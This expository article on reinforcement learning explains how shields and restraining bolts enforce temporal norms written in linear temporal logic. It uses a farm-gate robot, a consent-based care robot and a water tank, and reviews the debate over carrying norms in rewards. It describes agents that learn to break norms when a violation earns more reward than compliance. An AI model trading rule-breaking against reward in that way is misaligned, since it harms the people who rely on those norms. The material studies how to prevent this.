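# Shields and restraining bolts: enforcing temporal norms outside an agent's learned reward

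## Temporal norms and the places where they can be enforced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Engineers use the method to build controllers for robots and autonomous vehicles, and a variant that bases the reward on human judgments helped make language models useful. But the behaviour with the highest total reward may break rules that people take for granted. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give the examples of stopping at a red light and helping an injured person, and observe that agents trained on reward alone quite often learn to violate such rules.

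A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and the agent is able to break it. Some norms concern a single moment, while others concern the order of events, such as closing the gate before leaving. Two methods of getting a reinforcement-learning agent to follow rules about sequences date from the late 2010s. A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. A restraining bolt, named after a device fitted to droids in *Star Wars*, tracks whether the agent follows the rule and adds reward when it does; a later version penalizes violations instead. In both cases a person writes the rule in a formal language, and a component separate from the agent's own reward applies it.

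### What the agent maximises

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. For a robot that carries feed between the fields of a farm, the process has a set of states (where the robot is, how much feed it carries) and a set of actions (drive, unload, open a gate, close a gate). The transition probability Pr(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. One action can have several outcomes because the robot's wheels sometimes slip. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, such as 10 points for a delivery. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

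A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a 10-point delivery three steps away counts for 7.29 points now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

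Q-learning is a standard way of finding such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

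Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose the entry is 5, the step brings a reward of 1, and the best entry in the new state is 10. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 9 = 10, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises to 5.5. Over thousands of steps, the entries for earlier choices come to reflect the rewards at the end of the route. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates.

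This arithmetic is the same wherever the numbers come from. A programmer may write the reward function by hand, or a system may infer it from demonstrations, feedback or preferences, in which case it is a learned reward. Either way, the reward channel is the numerical signal itself.

### A rule about the order of events

The farmer now adds a rule that if the robot opens the gate, it must close it before leaving. One morning, the robot opens the gate, unloads, closes the gate and leaves. On another, it opens the gate, unloads, leaves, and comes back an hour later to close the gate. The same four events occur on both mornings, and none of them is wrong by itself, but the second order breaks the rule. A norm is temporal when whether it is fulfilled depends on a sequence of events rather than on a single state or action.

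Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such rules. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators for time. ○φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and that φ holds at every step before that one. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: ◇φ, "eventually φ", and □φ, "always φ". Computer scientists first used LTL to specify concurrent programs, which may run forever, so its formulas are about infinite sequences. A robot's working day ends. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine the version for finite sequences, LTLf, in which "always" means up to the last step and "eventually" means no later than the last step. In LTLf the gate rule is

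□(open → ¬(¬close U leave))

The inner part of the formula, "¬close U leave", is true when the robot leaves without first closing the gate. The rest of the formula requires this part to be false at every step where the robot opens the gate.

A labelling function links the words in the formula to the world by mapping each state to the set of statements that are true there. Neufeld and colleagues concede that having such a function is a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that object detection from images might supply one. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adds the agent's current action to the labels, because norms often forbid an act whatever state results from it. The gate rule also needs action labels, since opening, closing and leaving are all actions the robot takes.

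A formula is true or false of a whole sequence, but an enforcer needs a verdict at every step, which it gets from an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one step at a time. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, and three states are enough for the gate rule. In *clear*, the robot has no duty to close the gate. In *owing*, it has opened the gate and not yet closed it. In *broken*, it has left with the gate open. If at most one event happens per step, the automaton changes state as follows.

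| Current state | open | close | leave | any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | owing | clear | clear | clear |
| owing | owing | clear | broken | owing |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The machine starts in *clear*, and the formula is true of a sequence if the machine ends in *clear* or *owing*. Ending in *owing* is acceptable because a robot that is still in the field at nightfall with the gate open has not broken the rule as the farmer phrased it. On the first morning, the machine moves from *clear* to *owing* when the gate opens, stays there during unloading, returns to *clear* when the gate closes and remains there when the robot departs. On the second morning, it again moves to *owing* and stays there during unloading, but the departure moves it to *broken*. Closing the gate an hour later changes nothing, because no transition leads out of *broken*. The version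 of the bolt that levies fines uses the same machine with the accepting and rejecting states swapped, so that it recognises violations instead of compliance.

The Markov restriction remains. Suppose the robot has no gate sensor, so its state contains only its location and its load. When it stands at the exit with an empty hopper, its state is the same whether or not it has closed the gate behind it. A policy that maps states to actions must treat both cases alike, so no reward can teach the robot to turn back exactly when it has left the gate open.

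The remedy is the product construction, in which each state is a pair (q, s) of an automaton state q and an environment state s. (*owing*, exit) and (*clear*, exit) therefore have separate entries in the Q-table. Under action a, the move from (q, s) to (q′, s′) has probability Pr(s, a, s′) if the automaton goes from q to q′ on the labels of that step, and probability 0 otherwise. A reward for following a rule about the past can now depend on the present pair alone. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) relies on a theorem by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi that every policy on the product corresponds to a history-dependent policy on the original problem that earns the same rewards, and vice versa. Ordinary Q-learning on the product therefore solves the original problem. The agent receives the automaton's state as one more feature of its situation, so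 nobody has to write the product out. Each further norm adds another automaton and multiplies the number of possible states, so an environment with 1,000 states and five norms of three states each gives up to 243,000 combinations.

### Safety, liveness and the kinds of norm

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined two classes of temporal property that determine much of what an enforcer can do. Every violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can repair it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: the level of a water tank must never fall below one litre, and a valve must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. The second involves memory. The gate rule is also a safety property. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite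 stretch of behaviour. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, so someone who has waited a year for an answer still cannot prove a violation.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Stay in the field until you have closed the gate", written with U, forbids leaving before the gate is closed and requires that it be closed at some time. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains the sequences that never reach a point after which P can no longer be satisfied. The liveness property contains the sequences that either satisfy P or do reach such a point.

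The distinction is less clear on finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi call "liveness" a not fully appropriate term in LTLf, where every "eventually" must be satisfied by the end of the run. They also show that some familiar formulas change their meaning. On an infinite sequence, □◇check requires the robot to keep checking the fence forever, but on a finite one it is true whenever the robot checks the fence at the last step, even if it did nothing before then. The conditional form □(request → ◇answer) is still useful because it requires every request to be answered by the end of the run.

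The simplest norm is a prohibition, such as "never enter the neighbour's field" (□¬neighbour), which is an obligation to refrain. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two types of obligation that last for a period, according to the role of the deadline. An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once before the deadline, as when a customer must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. A customer who has not paid when the deadline arrives violates the obligation. A maintenance obligation requires something to hold at every moment up to the deadline, as when a customer must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. The customer can violate this obligation on any day before the deadline, which only ends the duty. Some achievement obligations continue after a missed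 deadline, as when the late customer still owes the money, but others lapse, such as an obligation to deliver a cake in time for a wedding.

A deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Pay eventually" cannot be violated at any finite point, but adding a 30-day limit makes a violation detectable on day 31. The distinction between achievement and maintenance obligations is also less sharp than the examples suggest. "Once you have opened the gate, close it before leaving" is an achievement obligation, and "once you have opened the gate, do not leave until you have closed it" is a maintenance obligation, but Neufeld and colleagues' 2024 formalization gives both the formula above.

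Permissions matter here mainly as exceptions. A farmer might forbid leaving the gate open but allow it when the vet's car is right behind. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish an explicit permission to park from a lack of evidence that parking is forbidden. An exception to a standing ban must be explicit. Permissions can also expire, as when a customer may return goods only within 30 days of delivery.

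The hardest kind is the contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when the agent breaks another norm. Soldà and colleagues use philosophers' stock example, the "gentle murder", in which one must not kill, but anyone who does kill must do it gently. Killing gently is still killing, so the murderer seems obliged to do what is forbidden, and standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) treats that as a contradiction. A milder case comes from the computer game in which Neufeld and colleagues tested their 2024 method. A travelling merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must give up its goods instead of fighting.

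Contrary-to-duty obligations show how norms differ from the constraints that engineers usually impose. A norm describes ideal behaviour, and an agent that breaches it still has obligations. LTLf has no operator for "ought", and both papers by Neufeld and colleagues stress that no LTLf formula faithfully expresses an obligation. A formula can only sort sequences into those that comply and those that do not, so the normative force has to come from what the enforcer does with that classification.

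### Two senses of "outside"

Enforcement "outside the learned reward" can mean two things. In the first sense, an authority writes the norm instead of an algorithm inferring it from data. In the second sense, the norm also bypasses the reward channel and applies directly to the agent's actions.

A shield is outside in both senses. Alshiekh and colleagues begin with a safety specification in temporal logic and an abstraction, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. From these they set up and solve a game between the system and its environment to compute in advance which actions keep every violation avoidable. During training and afterwards, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. They point out that the shield does not need to alter the reward signal because it corrects the actions directly.

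A restraining bolt is outside in the first sense only. De Giacomo and colleagues assume an authority that has its own formulas and may observe features of the world that the agent cannot. The bolt tracks the state of each formula's automaton, passes that state to the agent, and adds a reward whenever the sequence so far satisfies the formula. The agent maximises the sum of its own reward and the bolt's, and can still take any action.

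This distinction applies whether or not the agent's own reward is learned. In the merchant's game, a programmer wrote the reward, which gives points for gathering wood and ore and for unloading them at the market. Both senses would stay the same if that reward were instead inferred from human feedback, because they concern who wrote the norm and what the norm acts on.

Suppose the farm robot is at the exit with the gate open behind it, in the state (*owing*, exit). A shield removes "leave" from its options until it has closed the gate, whatever the entries in its Q-table. Under a bolt it can still leave, and what it learns to do depends on whether compliance is worth more than the return it loses by turning back. If turning back loses 20 points of return in missed deliveries and the bolt makes compliance worth 15, the optimal policy is to drive off and leave the gate open. If the bolt makes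 compliance worth 25, the optimal policy is to go back and close it.

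## The dispute over carrying norms in a reward function

Under a restraining bolt, the farm robot closes the gate only if the reward for compliance exceeds the reward from the deliveries it misses. Some researchers object to making compliance with a norm depend on this comparison. Their objections began as a response to a proposal about learned rewards, but some apply to any reward function, including one that an authority writes by hand.

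Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark suggested in 2016 that AI systems could acquire human values through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be close to optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) acknowledge that explicit rules seem too rigid to work across many domains and that a system that learns from what people do can adapt, but they conclude that IRL alone cannot train an agent to be moral. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) support this conclusion with an experiment in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*.

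Between them, the two papers support four charges:

- A reward on single states cannot express a norm that depends on history.
- When an agent adds up rewards, a large enough gain can pay for a violation.
- A reward function inferred from behaviour does not reveal which norm the system has learned, so nobody can inspect, contest or amend it.
- Demonstrations carry no information about situations that never occur in them.

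The objections about history and about gains apply to rewards in general. The other two concern learned rewards, so they mostly do not apply to a restraining bolt with a hand-written formula.

### One state, two histories

Kasenberg and colleagues imagine a robot that looks after a sick person and should give care exactly when the person wants it. The person occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the latest signal stands until the next one. The robot's state records three facts: whether it gave care at the previous step, whether the person is now giving consent, and whether the person is now withdrawing it.

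On Monday the patient consents at 9:00, but the robot has a fault and does nothing. At 9:01 the patient gives no signal. On Tuesday the patient withdraws consent at 9:00, the robot rightly does nothing, and at 9:01 there is again no signal. The robot's state at 9:01 is the same on both days: no care at the previous step and no signal now. On Monday the robot ought to give care at that point, and on Tuesday it must not. In temporal logic the norm is

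□[(consent → (○care U withdrawal)) ∧ (withdrawal → (¬○care U consent))]

where "care" is true at a step if the robot gave care at the step before.

In the experiment, a planner that followed this formula demonstrated the right behaviour in 30 runs of 30 steps. Each signal had a 0.1 probability of arriving at any given step. A standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, and a second robot acted on it. Kasenberg and colleagues found that in each of 500 trials, the second robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

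This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the robot's last action can substitute for the missing memory. The policy "obey a signal if there is one, and otherwise repeat your last action" depends only on the present state, and a robot that begins by giving no care and never slips will follow the norm perfectly with it. The policy fails only after a fault like Monday's, which it repeats until the next signal. A reward on pairs of states and actions could make this policy optimal. But the algorithm had one feature per state, so its rewards could depend only on states, and in this environment the present state doesn't affect what follows an action. Under any such reward, either constant care or constant neglect is an optimal policy, and each is wrong about half the time. That probably explains the error rates.

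The 2017 paper gives a cleaner example, a corridor with a room at each end, A and C, and a hall, B, between them. From either room the agent can only go to the hall, and from the hall it can go to either room. One norm requires an agent that has been in A to pass through B to C. Another requires an agent that has been in C to pass through B and not return to C. The correct route therefore repeats the sequence A, B, C, B, and the correct exit from the hall alternates between C and A.

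Suppose that a policy without memory sends the agent from B to C with a fixed probability x. In the long run the agent has come from C on a fraction x of its visits to the hall, and then errs with probability x. On the remaining visits it has come from A, and errs with probability 1 − x. The overall error rate is

x² + (1 − x)²

which is never below one half. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of every memoryless policy at 50%, but only a coin toss does that well. An agent that always takes the same exit is wrong on every visit to the hall, except perhaps the first. And for any reward on single transitions, some memoryless policy is optimal, so no such reward can make the alternating route the only best one.

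### What the theorems assume

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some combinations of task and environment have no matching Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the present transition. They prove this for each of three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, and a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They assume a finite environment, deterministic rewards and policies, and a fixed discount factor. They judge a reward by the return it gives from the starting state and leave aside how it affects learning.

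*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes the example of a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four straight-line policies better than all others. This is because a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal, so a reward that makes "always north" and "always east" optimal also makes zigzagging between north and east optimal.

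Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their paper gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if one exists and reports failure if none does, but the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. The paper also proves that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for norms, which people expect to carry from one place to another.

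Skalse and Abate define a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. If the task is only to make one particular policy optimal, and that policy is memoryless and deterministic, a suitable Markov reward always exists. It can give 0 for the actions the policy picks and −1 for all others.

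Skalse and Abate derive three limits from the stricter definition. One, on combining several objectives, is relevant to penalties and is discussed below. In another, they prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second reward function can make an agent more cautious while ranking all trajectories as before. For example, an agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 points or nothing to a certain 5. The only changes to the return that preserve the ranking of all trajectories are rescaling it and adding a constant, and neither changes that preference.

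Skalse and Abate's last result is about rules such as "you should always be able to return to the start". This rule requires the agent to keep the option of returning, whether or not it ever returns. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward accordingly. But no single reward is right for every environment, unless the rule's dependence on the environment makes no difference. Replacing rewards with linear temporal logic (LTL) does not help because, as Skalse and Abate note, LTL formulas also describe only what does happen and cannot state what could happen.

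### Memory as a reply

Both the hall and the grid become easy if the agent also remembers which room it came from in the hall and which way it last moved on the grid. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the limits in Abel and colleagues' paper hold for rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. Defenders of reward can accept all those counterexamples and enlarge the state, as the product construction does for the gate rule.

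Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues addressed this with the reward machine, an automaton that assigns a different reward function to each of its states. The care robot needs a machine with two states, *wanted* and *unwanted*. A consent signal moves the machine to *wanted*, and a withdrawal moves it to *unwanted*. In *wanted*, the robot gets 1 point for giving care and loses 1 for not giving it. In *unwanted*, the signs are reversed. If the robot can also see the machine's state, it can tell Monday from Tuesday at 9:01. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to noisy rewards, which the original cannot represent because its outputs are fixed numbers.

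A reward machine has finite memory. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), it can distinguish histories only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can do so, which rules out unlimited counting. A few states are enough to track "no more than three doses a day", but no reward machine can check that the robot has returned as many keys as it borrowed if the number has no upper bound. The automata behind LTLf formulas have the same limitation, so shields and bolts have no advantage over reward machines in this respect.

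Kasenberg and colleagues anticipate this reply under the heading "Add it to the state space". They agree that one extra fact would fix the care robot, but ask how anyone would know which fact to add for a norm the agent has yet to learn. A designer who knows exactly what to record practically knows the norm already, which leaves IRL little to do. Recording the agent's whole past is no better, because the agent then never meets the same state twice and has nothing to generalise from. The remaining option is a mechanism that works out what to remember while it learns the reward. Their own method does this by searching for a temporal formula, and they allow that other mechanisms might too.

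Researchers have since built several methods for learning reward machines. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) presents an algorithm that infers one through experiments, on the premise that history-dependent tasks are arguably more common in practice than Markovian ones. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) infers one from a teacher's answers about which sequences are better. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) infer the relevant events from data, so nobody has to list them in advance. They tested the method in small simulated worlds, including an office and a kitchen at breakfast. It needs a reward signal to learn from, which observing people does not provide.

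The objection that a reward cannot carry a temporal norm because it ignores history holds for rewards defined only on the current state, but not for all rewards. State-only rewards are still the usual choice. Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms that learn rewards from human feedback fit a single Markov reward to their data. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether adding the missing memory counts as part of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Arnold and colleagues say that any process for adding it would be external to IRL, and a defender can reply that it is an ordinary part of a better IRL.

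### Violations at a price

Arnold and colleagues describe a shop in which a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught without a receipt is 100. If the chance of getting caught is below about 30%, stealing is the best policy. The example appears in their discussion of bad data, since an IRL system that watches the thief will learn to steal. But their proposed remedy shows that they object to trading norms against reward. They propose that the agent should first satisfy its norms as far as possible, then maximise reward only among the remaining options.

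*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises a recent version of the objection, criticising an earlier architecture, AJAR, for turning ethical evaluations into rewards that the agent can balance against task performance. It accepts such balancing for ethical decisions, which often call for compromise, but not for norms, where compliance is an obligation and not "a negotiable preference".

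Skalse and Abate's theorem on several objectives limits what can be achieved by making the penalty so large that no violation is worthwhile. The theorem concerns an agent with several reward functions, such as one for compliance and one for the task. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on these functions only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the separate returns. Strict priority, where compliance comes first and the task only breaks ties, is not a weighted sum except in degenerate cases. Neither is the rule "maximise task reward as long as compliance stays above a threshold".

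Suppose that one policy breaks a norm in 10% of runs and earns nothing, while another breaks it in 10.1% of runs and earns 5 points. Under strict priority, the first policy is better because it has fewer violations. With a penalty of 1,000 per violation, however, the two score −100 and −96, so the second ranks higher. A penalty of 10,000 puts them in the right order, but it fails if the violation rates are 10% and 10.01%. Any fixed penalty gives the wrong order when the gap between the violation rates is small enough.

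This does not refute the reply, because the theorem is about ranking every policy. A finite environment has only finitely many policies without memory or randomness, so some penalty is large enough that the optimal one violates the norm as little as possible. But the designer has to find that penalty, and Skalse and Abate say that even approximating strict priority with weights requires prior knowledge of the maximum returns. When the task reward is itself learned, its maximum may be unknown. A penalty that was large enough in training can be too small when the agent has more to gain by violating the norm. Large penalties therefore answer the objection for an agent that has found the optimal policy in an environment its designers understand, but they give no guarantee for a half-trained agent or an unfamiliar setting.

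*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) favours several reward functions over one because separate functions can represent separate moral reasons. But it criticises a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for ranking those functions in a fixed order of strict priority, which gives each reason the same relative importance in every situation. A ban on entering the neighbour's field should outweigh a delivery, but it should probably give way if someone is lying injured there. Neither a single penalty nor a single ranking handles both cases unless someone writes the exception into the norm.

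### Norms that nobody can read

Suppose the care robot only ever watches patients who have given consent and never withdraw it. "Always give care" and "give care when the patient wants it" then fit the demonstrations equally well, and the patient's family cannot tell from a table of numbers which one the robot has learned. Arnold and colleagues argue that accountability needs more than correct behaviour. A person may want to know why a robot is standing in a queue, and "this is what I have seen people do", "I want a ticket" and "this is how queues work" are different answers. An observer can also misjudge the norm behind a behaviour. If one carer calls a nurse for a patient in pain and another holds the patient's hand, both may be following the same norm.

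Adding memory to the reward function only partly answers this objection. A reward machine whose states and events have plain names is about as readable as a temporal formula, and the family could find the *unwanted* state and check the reward attached to it. If the memory consists of the hidden states of a recurrent neural network, an option Kasenberg and colleagues consider, it restores expressiveness but makes the norm harder to find.

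Their alternative, norm inference, searches for an LTL formula instead of a reward. The formula should be short, and the demonstrations should satisfy it much better than random behaviour would. They measure how badly a run violates a formula by counting the time steps that would have to be deleted for the rest to comply, giving later steps less weight. The method gave reasonable results even where there was no norm to find. In 50 trials on a 4 × 4 grid, the demonstrator maximised a random reward, and in many cases an agent following the inferred formulas earned nearly as much. But the search is slow, and they expect it would take a long time to find the consent norm. They do not show that norm inference succeeds on the care robot, where they show that IRL fails.

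On this charge, the critics have the stronger argument about learned rewards. The best reply is to write down part of the norm, which is what they asked for. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023), though sympathetic to learning, also recommends combining explicit moral principles with reinforcement learning, and includes safety constraints among its examples.

### Situations outside the demonstrations

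An agent that learns by watching cannot choose what it sees, so it may miss situations that are rare, and good demonstrators will never show it those that people rightly avoid. Trial and error is no substitute, because the agent would have to do something harmful, such as stabbing a person, to learn not to do it. Arnold and colleagues regard this as a main reason for having norms, since a prohibition spares everyone the experience of what it prohibits. They illustrate the point with a 3 × 3 grid that has two goals, the nearer of which offers a high reward but is off limits. An ordinary learner goes to the nearer goal, whereas an agent that also has the one-line rule "never be in the upper-left corner" learns to go to the permitted one.

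Defenders of learned rewards can make the same charge against written norms. A written norm applies in places the agent has never visited, but only if its author thought of the relevant kind of case. A learned reward assigns a value to every situation its features can describe, including many that no rule-writer foresaw, and Arnold and colleagues themselves acknowledge that IRL can generalise to unseen states. However, that value may be wrong, and the demonstrations would not reveal the error.

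Neither side has a full answer to cases that the norm's author and the demonstrators both missed. Arnold and Scheutz, two of the original critics, concede this in a later article, *Understanding the spirit of a norm*. They write that no existing proposal, whether based on logic or on data, has addressed how to capture a norm's purpose, and an agent can follow a norm's wording while defeating that purpose. A rule gives no guidance on cases outside its terms, while a learned reward returns a number for every case, even when no evidence supports it.

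### Four tests for an enforcer

The charges translate into questions that apply equally to a shield, a restraining bolt and a bolt that levies fines.

1. Can it treat the same action in the same place differently after different histories, and does someone have to specify in advance what it keeps track of?
2. Does the norm still hold when breaking it would bring a larger gain than the designers expected, including while the agent is still learning?
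3. Can a person who did not build the system read the norm, dispute it and change it without retraining everything else?
4. Does the norm apply in situations that the agent has never met, and what happens in situations that the norm's author never considered?

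## Shields: removing forbidden actions before they are taken

A shield prevents an agent from carrying out a forbidden action, however much reward the action would bring. The idea comes from hardware design, where a designer may have a complex circuit and a few rules that it must never break. Model checking, which automatically proves that a design obeys its rules, often cannot handle a large circuit. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design directly from a specification, but the specification has to describe everything the design should do, and writing it can be as hard as building the design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed leaving the design as it is and generating only a small extra component, the shield, which reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a critical rule. An inspector then needs to certify only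 the shield, whatever the circuit does.

The first example from Bloem and colleagues is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green lights together, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both lights have been red. The controller may also have timers, car sensors and pedestrian buttons, but the shield does not depend on them. Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in such a controller. One occasionally moved the green light straight from the farm road to the highway, and the other left the farm road's light unchanged when an emergency vehicle approached. In a 15-step test run, the shield turned both lights red at the two steps where the bugs occurred and left every other output unchanged.

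A shield that kept both lights red forever would obey all three rules, but it would also stop the traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness, so the shield changes an output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. The shield also has to act at once, because traffic lights must show something at every moment. It must choose a correction without knowing what will happen next, whereas earlier methods of enforcing rules on running programs halted the program or held back its actions until they proved harmless.

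The 2015 method assumes that violations are rare. After correcting one, the shield may deviate from the design's outputs for a limited number of steps. If the design makes a second mistake during this period, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits the size of its corrections. The assumption that violations are rare doesn't fit a learning agent, which tries actions more or less at random early in training. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the shield's construction to suit such agents.

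### A game against the environment

A car heading for a cliff has to brake while it can still stop. Similarly, a shield has to intervene before the agent reaches a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues use two automata to compute these states before training begins.

The first is the specification automaton, which works like the three-state machine for the gate and has an error state that corresponds to *broken*. The second is the abstraction, which reads the agent's actions and the labels of the resulting situations, and enters its own error state if it reads something the environment should be unable to do. The abstraction needs no probabilities or rewards and can omit everything irrelevant to the rule, so it can be small even when the real environment has infinitely many states. But it must be conservative, meaning it must allow everything the real environment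 can do, though it may also allow things that never happen.

Pairing the states of the two automata gives the states of a two-player safety game. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses observations that the abstraction allows. The system wins if play never reaches the specification's error state. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

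Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to find the winning region by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of states where the agent has already broken the rule. It then adds each state where the environment can respond to any action the agent takes with a move that leads into the set. It repeats this step until no more states can be added, and the states outside the set form the winning region. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

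The shield then follows a single rule. In a state g of the game, it allows an action a if every observation that could come next leads to a state in W:

allowed(g) = {a : every possible next state after a lies in W}

Every state in W has at least one such action, since otherwise the environment could force the play out of W. An agent that starts in W therefore always has an allowed action.

### The water tank

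Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, a controller sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and a closed one lets in nothing. In either case, 0 to 1 litres a second flow out. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn which levels need less energy.

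The tank must neither run dry nor overflow. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. For closing the valve, this rule is

□((open ∧ ○close) → (○○close ∧ ○○○close))

and the formula for opening it is the same with "open" and "close" exchanged.

The specification automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. It accepts levels from 1 to 99 litres, which leaves a margin of one litre at each end. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. Pairing the six automaton states with the 100 abstraction states gives 600 game states. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one error state and all observations that contradict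 the abstraction into another, for a total of 602.

Most of these states are in the winning region. The flow rates determine which ones are not:

| Valve | Seconds it must still keep this setting | Levels in the winning region (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| open for 1 second | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| open for 2 seconds | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| open for 3 seconds or more | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| closed for 1 second | 2 | 3 to 99 |
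| closed for 2 seconds | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed for 3 seconds or more | 0 | 1 to 99 |

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nobody draws any water, so the level rises by 6 litres. Opening at level x is safe only if

x + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, that is, x ≤ 93

and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, in which the level can fall by 3 litres. This is safe only if

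x − 3 × 1 ≥ 1, that is, x ≥ 4

so an open valve has to stay open until the tank holds 4 litres. If the valve has already been closed for three seconds or more, the controller can decide one second at a time. The shield then forces it to open the valve when the level drops below 2, because one more second could take the level below 1.

Suppose the tank holds 3.5 litres and the valve has been open for a while. If the controller closes it, the level may be 2.5 litres after one second and 1.5 after two. Both options are then bad, since opening the valve breaks the three-second rule and keeping it closed may lower the level to 0.5. The backward search adds the state at 1.5 litres in the first round and the one at 2.5 litres in the second. It never adds the original state, because the controller can leave the valve open there. The shield therefore removes only "close" at 3.5 litres. It does so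 even though the outflow might stop for the next three seconds, because the abstraction does not guarantee that.

Once a setting has lasted three seconds, the agent can choose whether to open a closed valve when the level is between 2 and 93 litres, and whether to close an open one when the level is between 4 and 97 litres. It can use this freedom to look for the levels that save energy.

Some rules are impossible to guarantee, whatever the agent does. If the tank held only 7 litres and the level had to stay between 1 and 6, opening the valve would never be safe, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, but keeping it closed would eventually let the tank run dry. No shield exists for such a rule, and Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements. The designer finds out that a rule is impossible to guarantee before the agent acts,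 whereas an agent that learned from penalties would have to discover it by failing.

### Before or after the agent's choice

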